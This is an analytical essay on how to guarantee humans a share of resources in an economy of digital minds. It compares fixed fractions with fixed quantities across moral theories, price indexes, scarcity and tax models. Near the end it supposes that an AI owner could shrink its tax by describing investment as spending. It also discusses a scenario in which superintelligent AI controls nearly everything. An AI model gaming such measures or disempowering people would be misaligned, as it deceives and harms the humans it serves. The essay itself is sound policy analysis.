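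At the earlier figure of 18 dollars a year for electricity, and ignoring hardware costs, one human's 12,500 dollars would run almost 700 digital minds, and the whole reserve of 100 trillion dollars would run about 5.6 trillion. If better hardware halves the running cost, the same Q displaces twice as many minds. A fixed quantity can therefore displace more minds even as it becomes a smaller share of total resources.

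A guarantee may also shorten digital minds' lives. The owner of a computer can delete an old mind and immediately run a newer, more productive one in its place. Shulman and Bostrom think this could produce huge numbers of minds that are mature from the start and could live for a very long time, but are deleted soon after they begin. If dying young is a serious deprivation for someone who could have lived long, these minds have an especially strong claim to resources that would keep them running.

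Abolishing the human reserve would not help digital minds for long. If copying were unrestricted, the freed resources would support more copies until wages fell back to subsistence. Existing digital minds would be better off in the long run only if society also limited copying. Without such a limit, the reserve's main long-run effect on digital minds is that fewer of them are created.

In a shrinking economy, by contrast, the loss falls on minds that already exist. Suppose an economy of 100 units reserves 10 for humans, and output halves. Under a 10% fraction, humans get 5 units and digital minds get 45. Under a fixed quantity, humans keep 10 and digital minds get 40. If the digital minds were already at subsistence, half of them could keep running under the fraction, but only 44% under the fixed quantity. With a reserve of 0.01%, the two guarantees would give almost the same result, so this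 objection to a fixed quantity matters mainly when the reserve is a large share of the economy.

### Existing minds and possible ones

On the total view, a reserve that shortens a life is as bad as one that prevents a life, if the same amount of well-being is lost. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Not creating a mind harms nobody, so a reserve that only slows down copying does no harm, whether it is a fraction or a quantity, but once digital minds exist, their losses count like anyone else's.

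Few people accept the strict view, since it implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Shulman and Bostrom expect weaker versions to appeal to more people. These versions give extra weight to existing people without ignoring everyone else, so they make a reserve easier to defend if humans set it up before most digital minds exist.

Whether a reserve takes anything from existing minds also depends on what we compare it with. In a growing economy, digital minds can pay 0.01% of their earnings to humans and still become richer every year, but they have less than they would without the guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom mention that many deontological theories, which are based on duties and rights, forbid redistributing other people's possessions. That could protect human property from digital minds, but it would count equally against taxing digital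 minds to pay humans. Reserving stars that nobody yet owns or uses avoids this problem under either guarantee.

All this assumes that these lives are good. If life at subsistence were worse than no life at all, preventing it would be a benefit, and above the crossover size the fixed fraction would prevent more such lives. But a mind that is cheap to run need not be unhappy, because its designers could give it intense pleasures and little pain, so we can't tell from its income alone whether another copy would be a gain or a loss.

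### Enough for each, priority and equality

Sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough, and that gains beyond that matter much less or not at all. For humans, it suggests reserving a fixed quantity per person. Shulman and Bostrom compare a human reserve to society's support for minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly and disabled people. That support usually depends on what people need, so the comparison also fits a fixed quantity better than a fraction.

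But digital minds are entitled to enough as well. This causes no conflict in an economy that can provide for everybody. If copying leaves some digital minds without enough to keep running, sufficiency protects only as much of the human share as humans need. If a fixed fraction had made every human a billionaire, it would be hard to justify to a digital mind facing deletion for lack of 18 dollars.

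Prioritarianism gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. One version takes the square root of each individual's well-being and adds up the results. Suppose there are n digital minds for each human, and each gets k times as much well-being from a unit of resources. The best division then gives a human

1/(1 + nk)

of the resources that she and those n minds share. If k is 1,000 and there is one digital mind per human, she gets about 0.1%. If there are a million per human, she gets a billionth. Priority for the worse off thus brings back dilution. If resources grow in step with the digital population, each human receives a roughly constant amount, but only a thousandth of what each digital mind gets.

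On an egalitarian view, the gap between groups can be bad in itself. *Better Futures* describes a future in which some people live short, natural human lives while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful digital ones, and suggests this could be a moral catastrophe if inequality is intrinsically bad. Which guarantee limits the gap depends on what digital minds do with their wealth.

If digital minds stop multiplying and grow rich, humans on a fixed quantity fall further behind them, while a fixed fraction keeps the ratio of incomes steady. If digital minds multiply until they reach subsistence, the fixed quantity keeps the ratio steady instead, with 12,500 dollars for each human and 18 for each digital mind, whatever the size of the economy. Under the fixed fraction, human incomes then keep rising while digital ones stay at 18. If the human share is 0.01%, resources per head are about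 equal when there are 10,000 digital minds for each human, but at a million to one each human has about 100 times as much as a digital mind. An egalitarian therefore needs to know whether copying will be limited before choosing between the guarantees.

### Giving weight to groups

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. He thought it was a problem for utilitarians, who would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong treats super-beneficiaries as a real version of this problem and looks for a theory based only on well-being that implies they should not replace humanity.

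Hong first argues that the standard theories fail to show that replacing humans is worse. Suppose ten super-beneficiaries replace one happy human, and each has 100 times the human's well-being. Total and average well-being both rise. A prioritarian view that counts the square root of each individual's well-being gives the human 1 and each newcomer 10, or 100 together. Even if well-being above the human maximum counts for nothing, ten lives at the maximum count for more than one. Repeating the exchange eventually leaves no humans. Strict person-affecting views block the argument only by making the two populations impossible to rank, so they don't imply that replacement is worse either.

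Hong's solution is to apply priority to groups. He adds up the well-being within each group, applies a function g that rises ever more slowly, and then adds the results for humans and super-beneficiaries:

overall value = g(human well-being) + g(super-beneficiary well-being).

Each additional digital mind now adds less as its group becomes better off, so at some point the same resources do more good for humans. If g is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best human share is about 0.1%. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, it is 0.01%, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's example. If g is the logarithm, each group gets about half.

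The same calculation works for other choices. The last row of the table uses −1/w, where w is a group's total well-being. This gives even more priority to the worse-off group.

| Function g | Human share, digital minds 1,000 times as efficient | 10,000 times as efficient | 1,000 times as efficient, in 100 separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% | 1% |
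| −1/w | 97% | 99% | 24% |

These results don't depend on the size of the economy, so Hong's theory does seem to support reserving a fraction. But it doesn't determine which fraction, because almost any percentage follows from some choice of g. If g is the square root, the right share falls tenfold whenever digital minds become ten times as efficient.

The last column shows a more serious weakness. Hong admits that his theory depends on how we divide minds into groups. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. He suggests that a group matters morally when membership helps to explain a large difference in well-being. This puts humans and super-beneficiaries in separate groups. But Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind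 differs from a cat's. These could well count as many groups under Hong's criterion, and every new kind of digital mind would then reduce the human share, much as new individuals do under equal division.

His calculation also assumes that human well-being rises in proportion to resources. That is reasonable if more resources mean more humans. If the number of humans stays the same and each one's well-being levels off, the answer changes. With the square root and the ceiling curve 1 − 1/x from the previous section, the best amount to reserve for humans grows only as the fourth root of the economy. If the economy grew 10,000 times larger, humans would get ten times as much, but their share would fall to a thousandth of its previous level. This result lies between a fixed fraction and a fixed quantity, but closer to a fixed quantity.

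### Dividing resources among moral views

Someone unsure which of these views is right could weight the value each view gives an outcome by her confidence in that view, add the results, and choose the outcome with the highest total. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that this method is prone to fanaticism, meaning that unlikely possibilities with enormous stakes dominate the decision. If she gives the total view a 1% chance of being correct, a loss of 10⁵⁴ lives still counts as an expected loss of 10⁵², far more than anything 8 billion humans could gain. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling uncertainty lead to this result. They find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even for someone who thinks it would probably be better to use everything for super-beneficiaries.

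One way to divide resources is to give each moral view a budget in proportion to one's confidence in it. A person who puts 1% of her confidence in views centred on humans would reserve 1% of resources for humans. Her confidence wouldn't change if the economy doubled or astronomers found more galaxies, so this method produces a fixed fraction. Bargaining between people who hold different views can lead to a similar division. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything, and a group's share would then reflect its chances of winning a fight.

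The objection is that people who hold a view may not need their whole budget. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people want a pleasant, recognisably human utopia and a minority holds the total view. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought counts about 20 billion reachable galaxies, so a 1% budget would be 200 million galaxies. If one is enough for the majority, reserving the rest of the budget would give them almost nothing more and deprive the minority of a great deal.

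Resources could first be divided by fraction, and people with different values could then trade their shares. Forethought points out that some groups may care about having resources soon or close to home, while others don't mind waiting or travelling. Those who want a human utopia could exchange their distant galaxies for an early and secure claim to nearby ones, which would leave them with something like a fixed quantity.

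Uncertainty about the size of the base is another reason for this exchange. In the earlier example, the reachable stock is either a million units or a billion. If each is equally likely, a 1% share takes about 5 million units from digital minds on average, far more than a fixed guarantee of 10,000. If 10,000 units would satisfy humans, a supporter of the total view, who cares only about the average number of lives, should much prefer to promise the fixed quantity.

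All of this depends on humans being satisfied. Forethought warns that the outcome of a bargain can depend on its timing. While people are still fairly poor, a modest amount may give them most of what they want. Once they are rich, they may mainly want things for which twice the resources are twice as good. A fixed quantity that both sides consider generous when they sign could then leave later humans wanting far more, with no claim to it.

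## What a fixed quantity is worth in a growing economy

A fixed quantity that is ample today can stop being ample as the economy grows. Its price may fall relative to other things people want, or new goods may appear that nobody had in mind when they set the quantity. The risk depends on whether the quantity is a sum of money, a basket of goods or a physical resource.

### Money

A sum fixed in dollars loses value to inflation, as some old treaty payments have. At 2% inflation, $12,500 a century from now will buy what $1,725 buys today. The usual remedy is to tie the payment to a price index. Statisticians price the same list of goods every year, and if the list costs 3% more, the payment rises by 3%.

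This works well while people keep buying the same things, but a new good has no earlier price to compare with. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* discusses a solution proposed by the economist William Nordhaus. Statisticians would estimate how much income a person would need without the new good to be as well off as she is with it, and compare that with her actual income.

Trammell objects that sometimes no income would be enough. He imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. More horses make people better off, but only up to a ceiling, which he thinks is below the standard of living of a middle-class American today. Yet, as he pointed out to Epoch AI, any index that doubles when the number of horses doubles will eventually rank the horse society above modern America. Not every new product causes this problem. A loaf of bread twice the usual size gives people nothing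 they couldn't get by buying two loaves, so it is easy to account for in an index.

*New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* estimates that economic welfare in the United States grew by at least 1.5% a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps by as much as 10%, depending on the measure. Over 200 years, the lower rate multiplies welfare by about 20 and the higher one by almost 200 million.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to measure well-being without price indexes by looking at how much money people will give up to reduce their risk of dying. They find that lifetime well-being in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with about a doubling on conventional calculations. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, they calculate that lifetime well-being fell by more than half. An index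 meant to preserve a standard of living would therefore be open to endless dispute. One that preserves only the power to buy a particular list of goods guarantees less but is much easier to administer.

It also matters whose spending the index follows. Trammell and Jones describe an economy in which productivity grows by 5% a year in food production and 1% a year in string quartets. Once people have plenty of food, they spend a growing share of their income on quartets. An index based on current spending then follows the price of quartets, so a person with an indexed payment can keep going to as many concerts as before.

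Digital minds might spend nothing on some things that humans buy, such as concerts and nursing. If they do 99.99% of all spending, a price index for the whole economy will follow the prices of what they buy, such as computing. Suppose computing gets 10% cheaper every year while the price of an hour of nursing stays the same. After 20 years, a payment to humans tied to this index will have fallen by 88% and will buy 88% less nursing. To prevent this, statisticians would have to base the index on what humans buy.

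### A basket of goods

With a guaranteed basket, the supplier bears the risk of higher prices. If surgery becomes ten times as expensive, a person entitled to surgery still gets it. But the basket contains only what its drafters knew about. A guarantee of everything the richest person consumed in 1800 would not have included antibiotics.

Trammell's talk includes a simple model of why this matters. The benefit from each kind of good has a ceiling, and the benefits from different kinds add up, so only new kinds of goods can raise the overall ceiling. One version of the model uses the curve 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of units of a good that a person consumes, and treats anything below one unit as worthless. If every good costs a dollar a unit and she spends C dollars evenly on L kinds of goods, her well-being is

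L × (1 − L/C).

At first there is one kind of good and she has 10 dollars, so her well-being is 0.9. The table shows her situation after inventors have raised the number of kinds to 100.

| Her guarantee | What she consumes | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of the original good | 10 units of one kind | 0.9 |
| 10 dollars, with prices unchanged | 2 units each of 5 kinds | 2.5 |
| A fraction of an economy that has grown 1,000-fold | 100 units each of 100 kinds | 99 |

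Money serves her better than the basket because she can spend it on new goods. She is now better off than anyone could have been with the original good alone, but she cannot afford most of what is for sale. A thousand times more money would have added only 0.1 to her well-being before the new goods were available, but would now add 96.5. People who judge what is ample by the goods available when they sign may therefore set the quantity far too low.

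The supplier could keep adding new goods to the basket. But if the basket must include whatever has become normal in the wider economy, its cost will rise with the economy, and it will no longer be a fixed quantity. A person could also invest part of a money payment and hope the returns keep up with growth, but she would bear the risk of bad investments.

### What becomes scarce

How far a fixed payment falls behind depends on which goods stay expensive once machines can do almost everything. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with Trammell and Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind.

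Imas emphasises services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing and live performance. His *What will be scarce?* compares automation with the history of farming. The share of American workers with farm jobs fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now, because food became cheap and people spent their extra income on other things. If machines make most goods cheap, people may similarly spend more on each other's services. In one of his experiments, in which people bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-made print by only 21%.

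Trammell thinks it more likely that machines will keep producing new things that people want. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, yogurt and yurts, they would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell accepts that either outcome is possible, and Imas says that economists lack the demand data to settle the question.

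A fixed quantity does better if Imas's scenario is right. If every human receives 12,500 dollars and spends half of it on the services of other humans, that half becomes additional income for those humans, however expensive the services become. Humans as a group can't be priced out of their own services unless digital minds want them too, and then the digital minds would be paying humans. Imas sees no reason to expect an AI to prefer dealing with humans. People who cannot work could still lose, and humans who also own a lot of capital may outbid the rest.

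If Trammell's prediction is right, machines would make the desirable new goods, and humans would have little to sell in exchange for them. People with only a fixed quantity of resources would therefore fall behind anyone whose income grows with the economy.

### Land and energy

A guarantee of ten robots would probably lose most of its value, because factories can keep making more robots. Trammell gave Patel the example of an economy in which one robot can become a hundred within a year while the number of ballerinas stays the same. A robot would then be worth far fewer ballet tickets. The supply of land, however, is nearly fixed, so landowners may get richer without doing anything.

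Natural resources earn at most about 5% of the world's income, according to Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which he wrote with Patel. He expects this to rise toward 100% if technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but it could stay low for a long time. If natural resources earn a share s of all income and humans own a fraction h of them, of average quality, humans can earn

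s × h

of the world's income by renting them out. With 0.01% of all natural resources, they would receive 0.0005% of world income now and nearly 0.01% in the end. A fixed physical quantity would then work like a fixed fraction of output, with no need for an index.

This works only if humans rent the resources out instead of using them for houses and parks, and only if the total supply stays fixed. If industry moves to other planets, the same hectares on Earth become a smaller share of all resources, and their rent may stop rising.

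The value of land also depends on its location, so a guarantee that specifies only an area could leave humans with the cheapest land. By Trammell's figures, a typical American house costs more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. He suggests that extremely rich people might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City.

Energy can become much more plentiful before its supply reaches a limit, so its price may fall for a long time. Suppose a person is guaranteed 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year, uses half at home, and sells the other half to pay for a beach holiday. The prices below are invented and adjusted for inflation.

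| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used at home | 10,000 kWh | 10,000 kWh |
| Price of energy | 10 cents per kWh | 2 cents per kWh |
| Income from the energy she sells | 1,000 dollars | 200 dollars |
| Price of a night at the beach | 100 dollars | 200 dollars |
| Nights she can afford | 10 | 1 |

Her home is as warm as before, and better appliances may let her do more with the same energy. But energy sells for a fifth of its former price and a night at the beach costs twice as much, so her holiday is a tenth as long. If the price of energy had instead risen tenfold relative to the beach, she could have stayed for 100 nights.

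Even the direction of such a change is hard to predict, as computing shows. Trammell offers a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it. But Patel points out that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent now than three years ago, because better AI models have given it more valuable uses.

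### Positional goods

Some things stay scarce however much the economy produces. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). They include goods and social positions that are scarce by nature or by convention, such as top jobs, and those that get worse as more people use them, such as quiet countryside. A positional good's value to its owner depends on what others have. Hirsch compared the competition for these goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

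If people care about status only among humans, they lose nothing when digital minds grow richer. Trammell describes a model by the economist Jordi Galí in which people care about how their consumption compares with others'. If every human receives the same fixed quantity and compares herself only with other humans, nobody's position changes even if digital minds become a million times richer.

The wish to have what others lack seems to be strong. In experiments that Imas ran with Kristof Madarasz, people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to have it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. But the people excluded were human, so we can't tell from these experiments whether anyone would get the same satisfaction from owning something that a digital mind could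 not have. Someone who does compare herself with digital minds might still feel better off than them if unrestricted copying keeps each one poor.

Competition for land is harder to avoid, because many poor digital minds can together outbid one richer human. A hectare in a sunny place receives about two million watts of sunlight, averaged over the year. Panels that capture a fifth of it could run 20,000 digital minds at 20 watts each. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth about 350,000 dollars a year. Even if panels and computers took most of this and left only a tenth for rent, the minds could pay 35,000 dollars a year, which a human with 12,500 dollars a year could not match.

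Trammell suggests that people who want political, philosophical or religious influence could get into an arms race, each having to spend more because the others do. If influence depends on one's share of total spending, a fixed quantity buys less of it as the economy grows. Humans might also lose the power to defend the guarantee. But 0.01% wouldn't buy much influence either, and until the economy reaches the crossover size, it would buy less than the fixed quantity would.

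If digital minds want human attention, humans control the whole supply and can charge for it. But a human who wants to persuade the public or sell a song may face a mostly digital public and trillions of competitors.

Other kinds of guarantee could deal with some of these problems better than money. Humans could reserve particular beaches, cities or forests for themselves, and nobody could outbid them. A fixed quantity wouldn't work for votes, because humans would lose influence whenever digital minds gained more votes. To keep their political influence, humans would need a fixed fraction of the votes.

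### Limits on how far a person could develop

Even someone with no interest in status might want to become much more intelligent or live for billions of years. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a small allotment could give people excellent lives and still severely limit what they could become. The essay assumes that superintelligent AI controls nearly everything but cares at least slightly about humanity. Goods and services would then be cheap, since the AI could make almost perfect use of whatever resources humans had. But people would always be limited by their share of matter, because a given amount can do only so much computing. Those with a tiny share could never grow to match the most powerful AIs.

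Larger minds would also run out of energy sooner. A store that could run one mind for a trillion years could run a mind a million times larger for only a million years. After the stars burn out, even the largest civilisations will have to live on the energy they have stored, and those that have stored little will have to shrink or end first.

The essay concludes that humanity should consider waiting, because people might get far more of the universe by delaying advanced AI, perhaps for 1,000 years, than by accepting a small share within ten. A 1,000-year delay would lose about 0.00002% of the reachable universe to cosmic expansion, at the rate Ord gives, while policy C gives up 99.99%. But humans would have to enforce a worldwide pause throughout, and people alive now would miss whatever advanced AI could do for their health and lifespan. The comparison also matters less to someone who is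 happy for digital minds to have the rest.

The argument counts against very small fractions as well as fixed quantities. If humans receive 0.01% of the Sun's output, each of 8 billion people has about 4.8 trillion watts, enough to run 240 billion minds at 20 watts each. A single mind that used all the Sun's energy would have 80 trillion times as much power as each person. People could match such a mind only if the fraction applied to far more than the Solar System's resources.

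If the fraction instead covers the whole reachable universe, each person would have at least 12,500 stars. Signals take years to travel between stars, so the essay suggests that a mind that needs to think quickly would have to stay around a single star. A person with even one star to herself could then, in principle, grow as large as any other fast-thinking mind.

But a fixed quantity could also give her that. One star for each of 8 billion people would take less than a tenth of a galaxy, and more stars would be useful mainly for living longer or creating more minds. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the quantity being small than to its being fixed, though a fixed quantity still sets a final limit, whereas a fraction lets the limit rise as civilisation spreads.

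Like the doubts about the 90% figure, all this matters most to people who would upload themselves or greatly expand their minds. The essay counts such minds, and even minds that were never human, as part of the future of humanity if humans would endorse them on reflection. For a person who stays biological, the more likely problem with a fixed quantity is that she could no longer afford somewhere pleasant to live.

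## What it takes to keep a fraction fixed

Suppose humans receive a single transfer of 0.01% of the world's assets. Nothing keeps their share at 0.01% after that. It falls if they spend too much of their income or if other owners' investments grow faster than theirs.

### How a share shrinks

Let r be the yearly return on human assets, c the part of their wealth that humans consume each year, and g the growth rate of all wealth. Human wealth then grows at r − c, and the human share of the total grows at

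r − c − g.

Humans' share of total wealth shrinks if their wealth grows more slowly than the total. Suppose their investments earn a return equal to the growth rate of total wealth (r = g), and they consume 3% of their wealth a year. Their share then halves about every 23 years. After about 230 years it is a thousandth of what it was, so a share of 0.01% has become 0.00001%.

The growth rate doesn't affect how fast the human share falls in this example, but it determines how much the loss matters. The share halves in 23 years whether r and g are both 3% or both 30%, but humans end up only as rich as they started in the first case and about 500 times richer in the second. When growth is that fast, people with a shrinking share mainly lose positional goods such as influence.

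The economist Thomas Piketty gave r − g, the rate of return minus the growth rate, a central role in his account of inequality. Jones notes in *Pareto and Piketty* that this has caused some confusion, partly because r − g also appears in the standard growth model, where it has no obvious connection with inequality. Here, the human share stays constant only if humans consume a fraction c = r − g of their wealth each year. If returns only match growth, any consumption shrinks their share.

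A fixed quantity that humans receive once and invest follows the same formula. Once the grant is made, it makes no difference whether the agreement defined it as 0.01% of all assets or as the same value in dollars. The table shows a grant of a million dollars that earns 5% a year while total wealth grows at 3%, all adjusted for inflation.

| Part of the grant consumed each year | Spending in the first year | Spending after a century | Share of all wealth after a century |
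|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 dollars | 402,000 dollars | Unchanged |
| 3% | 30,000 dollars | 222,000 dollars | 37% of the original share |
| 5% | 50,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars | 5% of the original share |
| 7% | 70,000 dollars | 9,500 dollars | 0.7% of the original share |

A person turns her grant into a fixed fraction by consuming 2% of it, or into a fixed quantity by consuming the whole 5% return.

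Poor people may not be able to keep their share of the assets. At today's output, a 0.01% share is far too little to live on, so anyone with no other income would have to sell it. If humans received a small fraction early, they could therefore lose it before growth made it valuable.

### Differences in saving and returns

If humans own very little of total wealth, its growth rate g is roughly the return digital minds earn minus the fraction of their wealth they consume, leaving aside newly claimed resources. Humans therefore keep their share only if they save and invest as well as digital minds do. If both earn the same return but humans consume 3% of their wealth a year and digital minds 1%, the human share halves about every 35 years.

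In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain why such gaps would stop correcting themselves. In the past, machines needed workers, so when the rich accumulated more machines, returns fell and wages rose. A family that had squandered its fortune could also go back to work. Once machines can do everything, neither correction happens, and people who spend their capital can essentially never recover it. If everybody then had the same luck, tax rate, saving rate and return, inequality would at least settle at some level. Trammell and Patel use an income Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person receives all the income. The highest on record for any country is 0.63. Persistent differences in saving or returns would push inequality higher still.

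Investors already earn different returns. The largest American university endowments have earned more than smaller ones, and the share of American corporate capital held by private firms, which most people cannot invest in, rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that humans would by default keep living off their investments in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned the capital at the start. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, citing Beren, gives the reasons: rapid change creates new kinds of capital, nobody can buy a fund that covers all of them, and AIs will know better than humans which to buy. In the formula, r would then fall below the return digital minds earn, so humans could lose their share even if they were just as thrifty.

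Some humans would probably save enough. Suppose r = g, 1% of people consume nothing from their grants, and the other 99% consume 3% a year. After 230 years, the human share would be about 1% of its original size, and the savers would own 91% of what remains. The average would be a poor measure of how most people were doing.

Trammell and Patel discuss rules that could limit this. A maximum spending rate would stop people from using up assets that they and their heirs will always need, much as a family trust can. A minimum spending rate would stop the wealth of the people who save most from outgrowing everyone else's, although they might pass off investment, such as research, as spending. American foundations have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but that would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher. A spending cap that held the human share constant would have to track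 r − g each year and would forbid all consumption whenever returns were no higher than growth.

### Topping the share up

A standing claim replaces what consumption and low returns take away. To keep humans at a fraction f of all wealth, the yearly transfer must be

f × (c + g − r)

of all wealth. In the first example, where the gap is 3%, keeping humans at 0.01% takes 0.0003% of all wealth a year, or 3 dollars from every million. Keeping them at 10% takes 0.3%. In effect this is a wealth tax on digital minds, though a very low one if the fraction is small.

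Humans can instead have a standing claim to a fraction of each year's output, which doesn't require them to own anything. They can also spend the whole payment, since next year's payment doesn't depend on what they saved. Suppose all income comes from capital, returns are 5% and growth is 3%. People with a one-off grant of wealth can then consume only two-fifths of their income if they want to keep their share. To match a standing claim to 0.01% of output, they would need a grant of 0.025% of all wealth. If returns equal growth, no one-off grant is large enough to replace the standing claim.

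*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing income after artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how much control they give people over capital. The ranking also roughly separates standing claims from one-off grants.

| Scheme, from least control to most | What people receive | Kind of guarantee | How the human share could shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | Repeated transfers, with no legal claim | The owners give less |
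| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Standing claim | The state pays less |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets the state owns | One-off grant to a common fund | The fund pays out too much or earns too little |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares in companies | One-off grant to each person | People sell the shares or spend too much |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment that each owner can shut down | One-off grant to each person | People sell the equipment or fail to replace it |

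A state could also top up any of the last three, which would make them partly standing claims.

Trammell and Ho usually start from the view that cash lets people choose, including whether to buy capital. They give three reasons why a state might hand out capital instead. People used to living on wages may save too little, concentrated ownership may give a few people too much power, and large funds may invest more cheaply. The first and third directly affect the formula, since a well-run common fund could lower c and raise r. Owners also keep receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, whereas a state may find it hard to tax that company.

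A standing claim can turn into a one-off grant if people are allowed to sell it or borrow against it. Someone who borrows against all her future payments gets a lump sum now and nothing later. Trammell and Ho therefore mention limits on such borrowing, like the American ban on borrowing against Social Security.

### Harvesting from AI owners

Trammell and Ho leave aside how the state would raise the money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study this for an economy where a single AI entity owns all the capital. They compare the entity's capital to a growing tree, and society must decide how much to harvest from it each year.

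Production in their model needs only capital, K, and each year it yields AK, which includes the old capital that hasn't worn out. The AI spends part of this on its own goals. The state can't tax that spending, and humans get nothing from it. Both the AI and humans have logarithmic preferences. Under these assumptions the AI always keeps the same proportion, γ, whatever the tax rate. The state takes a constant fraction τ of what the AI has kept, and humans consume it:

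human consumption = τγAK

next year's capital = (1 − τ)γAK.

The best rate for humans is τ = 1 − β, where β is the value they place on next year's well-being relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%, a common estimate of how much people discount the future each year.

To see why, suppose the state is taking 4% and considers taking 5% for one year. Human consumption rises by a quarter that year, but capital and consumption are about 1% smaller in every later year. With β at 0.96, all the later years together count 24 times as much as this one, so those losses cancel the gain. At any other rate, the state would do better to move a little toward 4%. The economy's growth rate doesn't affect the best rate, because with logarithmic preferences a 1% loss is equally bad for rich and poor.

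A 4% annual tax on capital is much heavier than a 4% tax on income, since it falls on the whole stock of capital. Suppose an AI's capital would grow by 20% a year after its own spending. Starting from 100 units, it would have 120 before tax. The state would take 4.8, nearly a quarter of the increase, so capital would grow by only 15.2%. The table starts with 100 units of capital and shows what humans receive at three rates.

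| Rate | Growth of capital | Humans receive in the first year | After 50 years | After 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 19.99% | 0.012 | 109 | 8.9 billion |
| 4% | 15.2% | 4.8 | 5,700 | 7.9 billion |
| 11% | 6.8% | 13.2 | 354 | 255,000 |

After about 13 years, humans receive more at 4% than at 11%. After about 147 years, they receive more at 0.01% than at 4%, but few people would wait that long for a larger payment. The model also has no physical limits on growth, so capital in the top row grows more than 700 billion-fold by year 150. If growth stopped sooner, payments at the lowest rate might never catch up.

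The 11% rate comes from a variant in which extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer later have reason to take more now. If capital doubled every year before tax, the best rate under the same preferences would be about 31%. A rate that suits one pace of growth can therefore be far from the best at another. This is a reason not to write a percentage into a permanent agreement unless preferences are close to logarithmic.

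Korinek and Lockwood give the AI's interests no weight. That may be reasonable for a machine with no well-being, but not for an economy of digital minds. If the AI's spending counts as much as human consumption, in the same logarithmic form and at the same discount rate, the best percentage to take in their model is only about 2%. If it counts about 400 times as much, the best percentage is 0.01%. Their result therefore supports taking a constant percentage more than any particular percentage.

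The trade-off with growth also depends on what the state taxes. Korinek and Lockwood note that a tax on rents, meaning income beyond what is needed to make an activity worthwhile, doesn't discourage investment. Land is the traditional source of rents, and they suggest that orbital slots and radio spectrum could become important ones. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income today. A claim to 0.01% of world income would take about a five-hundredth of that, so a tax on natural resources could pay for it without slowing growth. A claim to 10% would need other taxes as well, at least until natural resources earn a much larger share.

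### Measuring the total

Keeping humans' share at a fixed fraction requires an accurate estimate of total output. If an auditor misses half of all output, humans receive half of what the agreement promised.

Some of the difficulty would remain even if everyone acted in good faith. Trammell and Patel note that outsiders struggle to value a private firm whose main asset is secret technology, and that publishing the details could destroy that value. Even land is hard to value, since farmland has no price separate from that of its irrigation system. Korinek and Lockwood add that a resource such as rare earth deposits may look fixed even though investment could uncover more of it.

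Owners could also move things out of the base by relabelling them. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the tax falls on what remains after the AI's own spending, so an AI could reduce its tax by describing investment as spending. Under existing corporate taxes, firms can also usually deduct interest and the depreciation of their equipment. These deductions roughly exempt the normal return on capital, which a harvesting tax must cover.

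Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state's wealth might consist largely of the intellectual property that digital minds embody. A company that owns a mind can count it as an asset. If the mind becomes a free person, its skills are no longer anybody's property and would not be counted, just as national accounts don't count a surgeon's training as part of her wealth. Freeing digital minds could therefore greatly shrink the measured wealth from which the fraction is taken, without changing what the economy produces. Reserving a fraction of output instead would largely avoid this problem.

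Capital can also leave the area that the auditor covers. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she puts all new investment in the low-tax country, it will hold twice as much of her capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return. At a 100% return, this takes a year. Robot factories that need no local workers could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space, where no country has jurisdiction.

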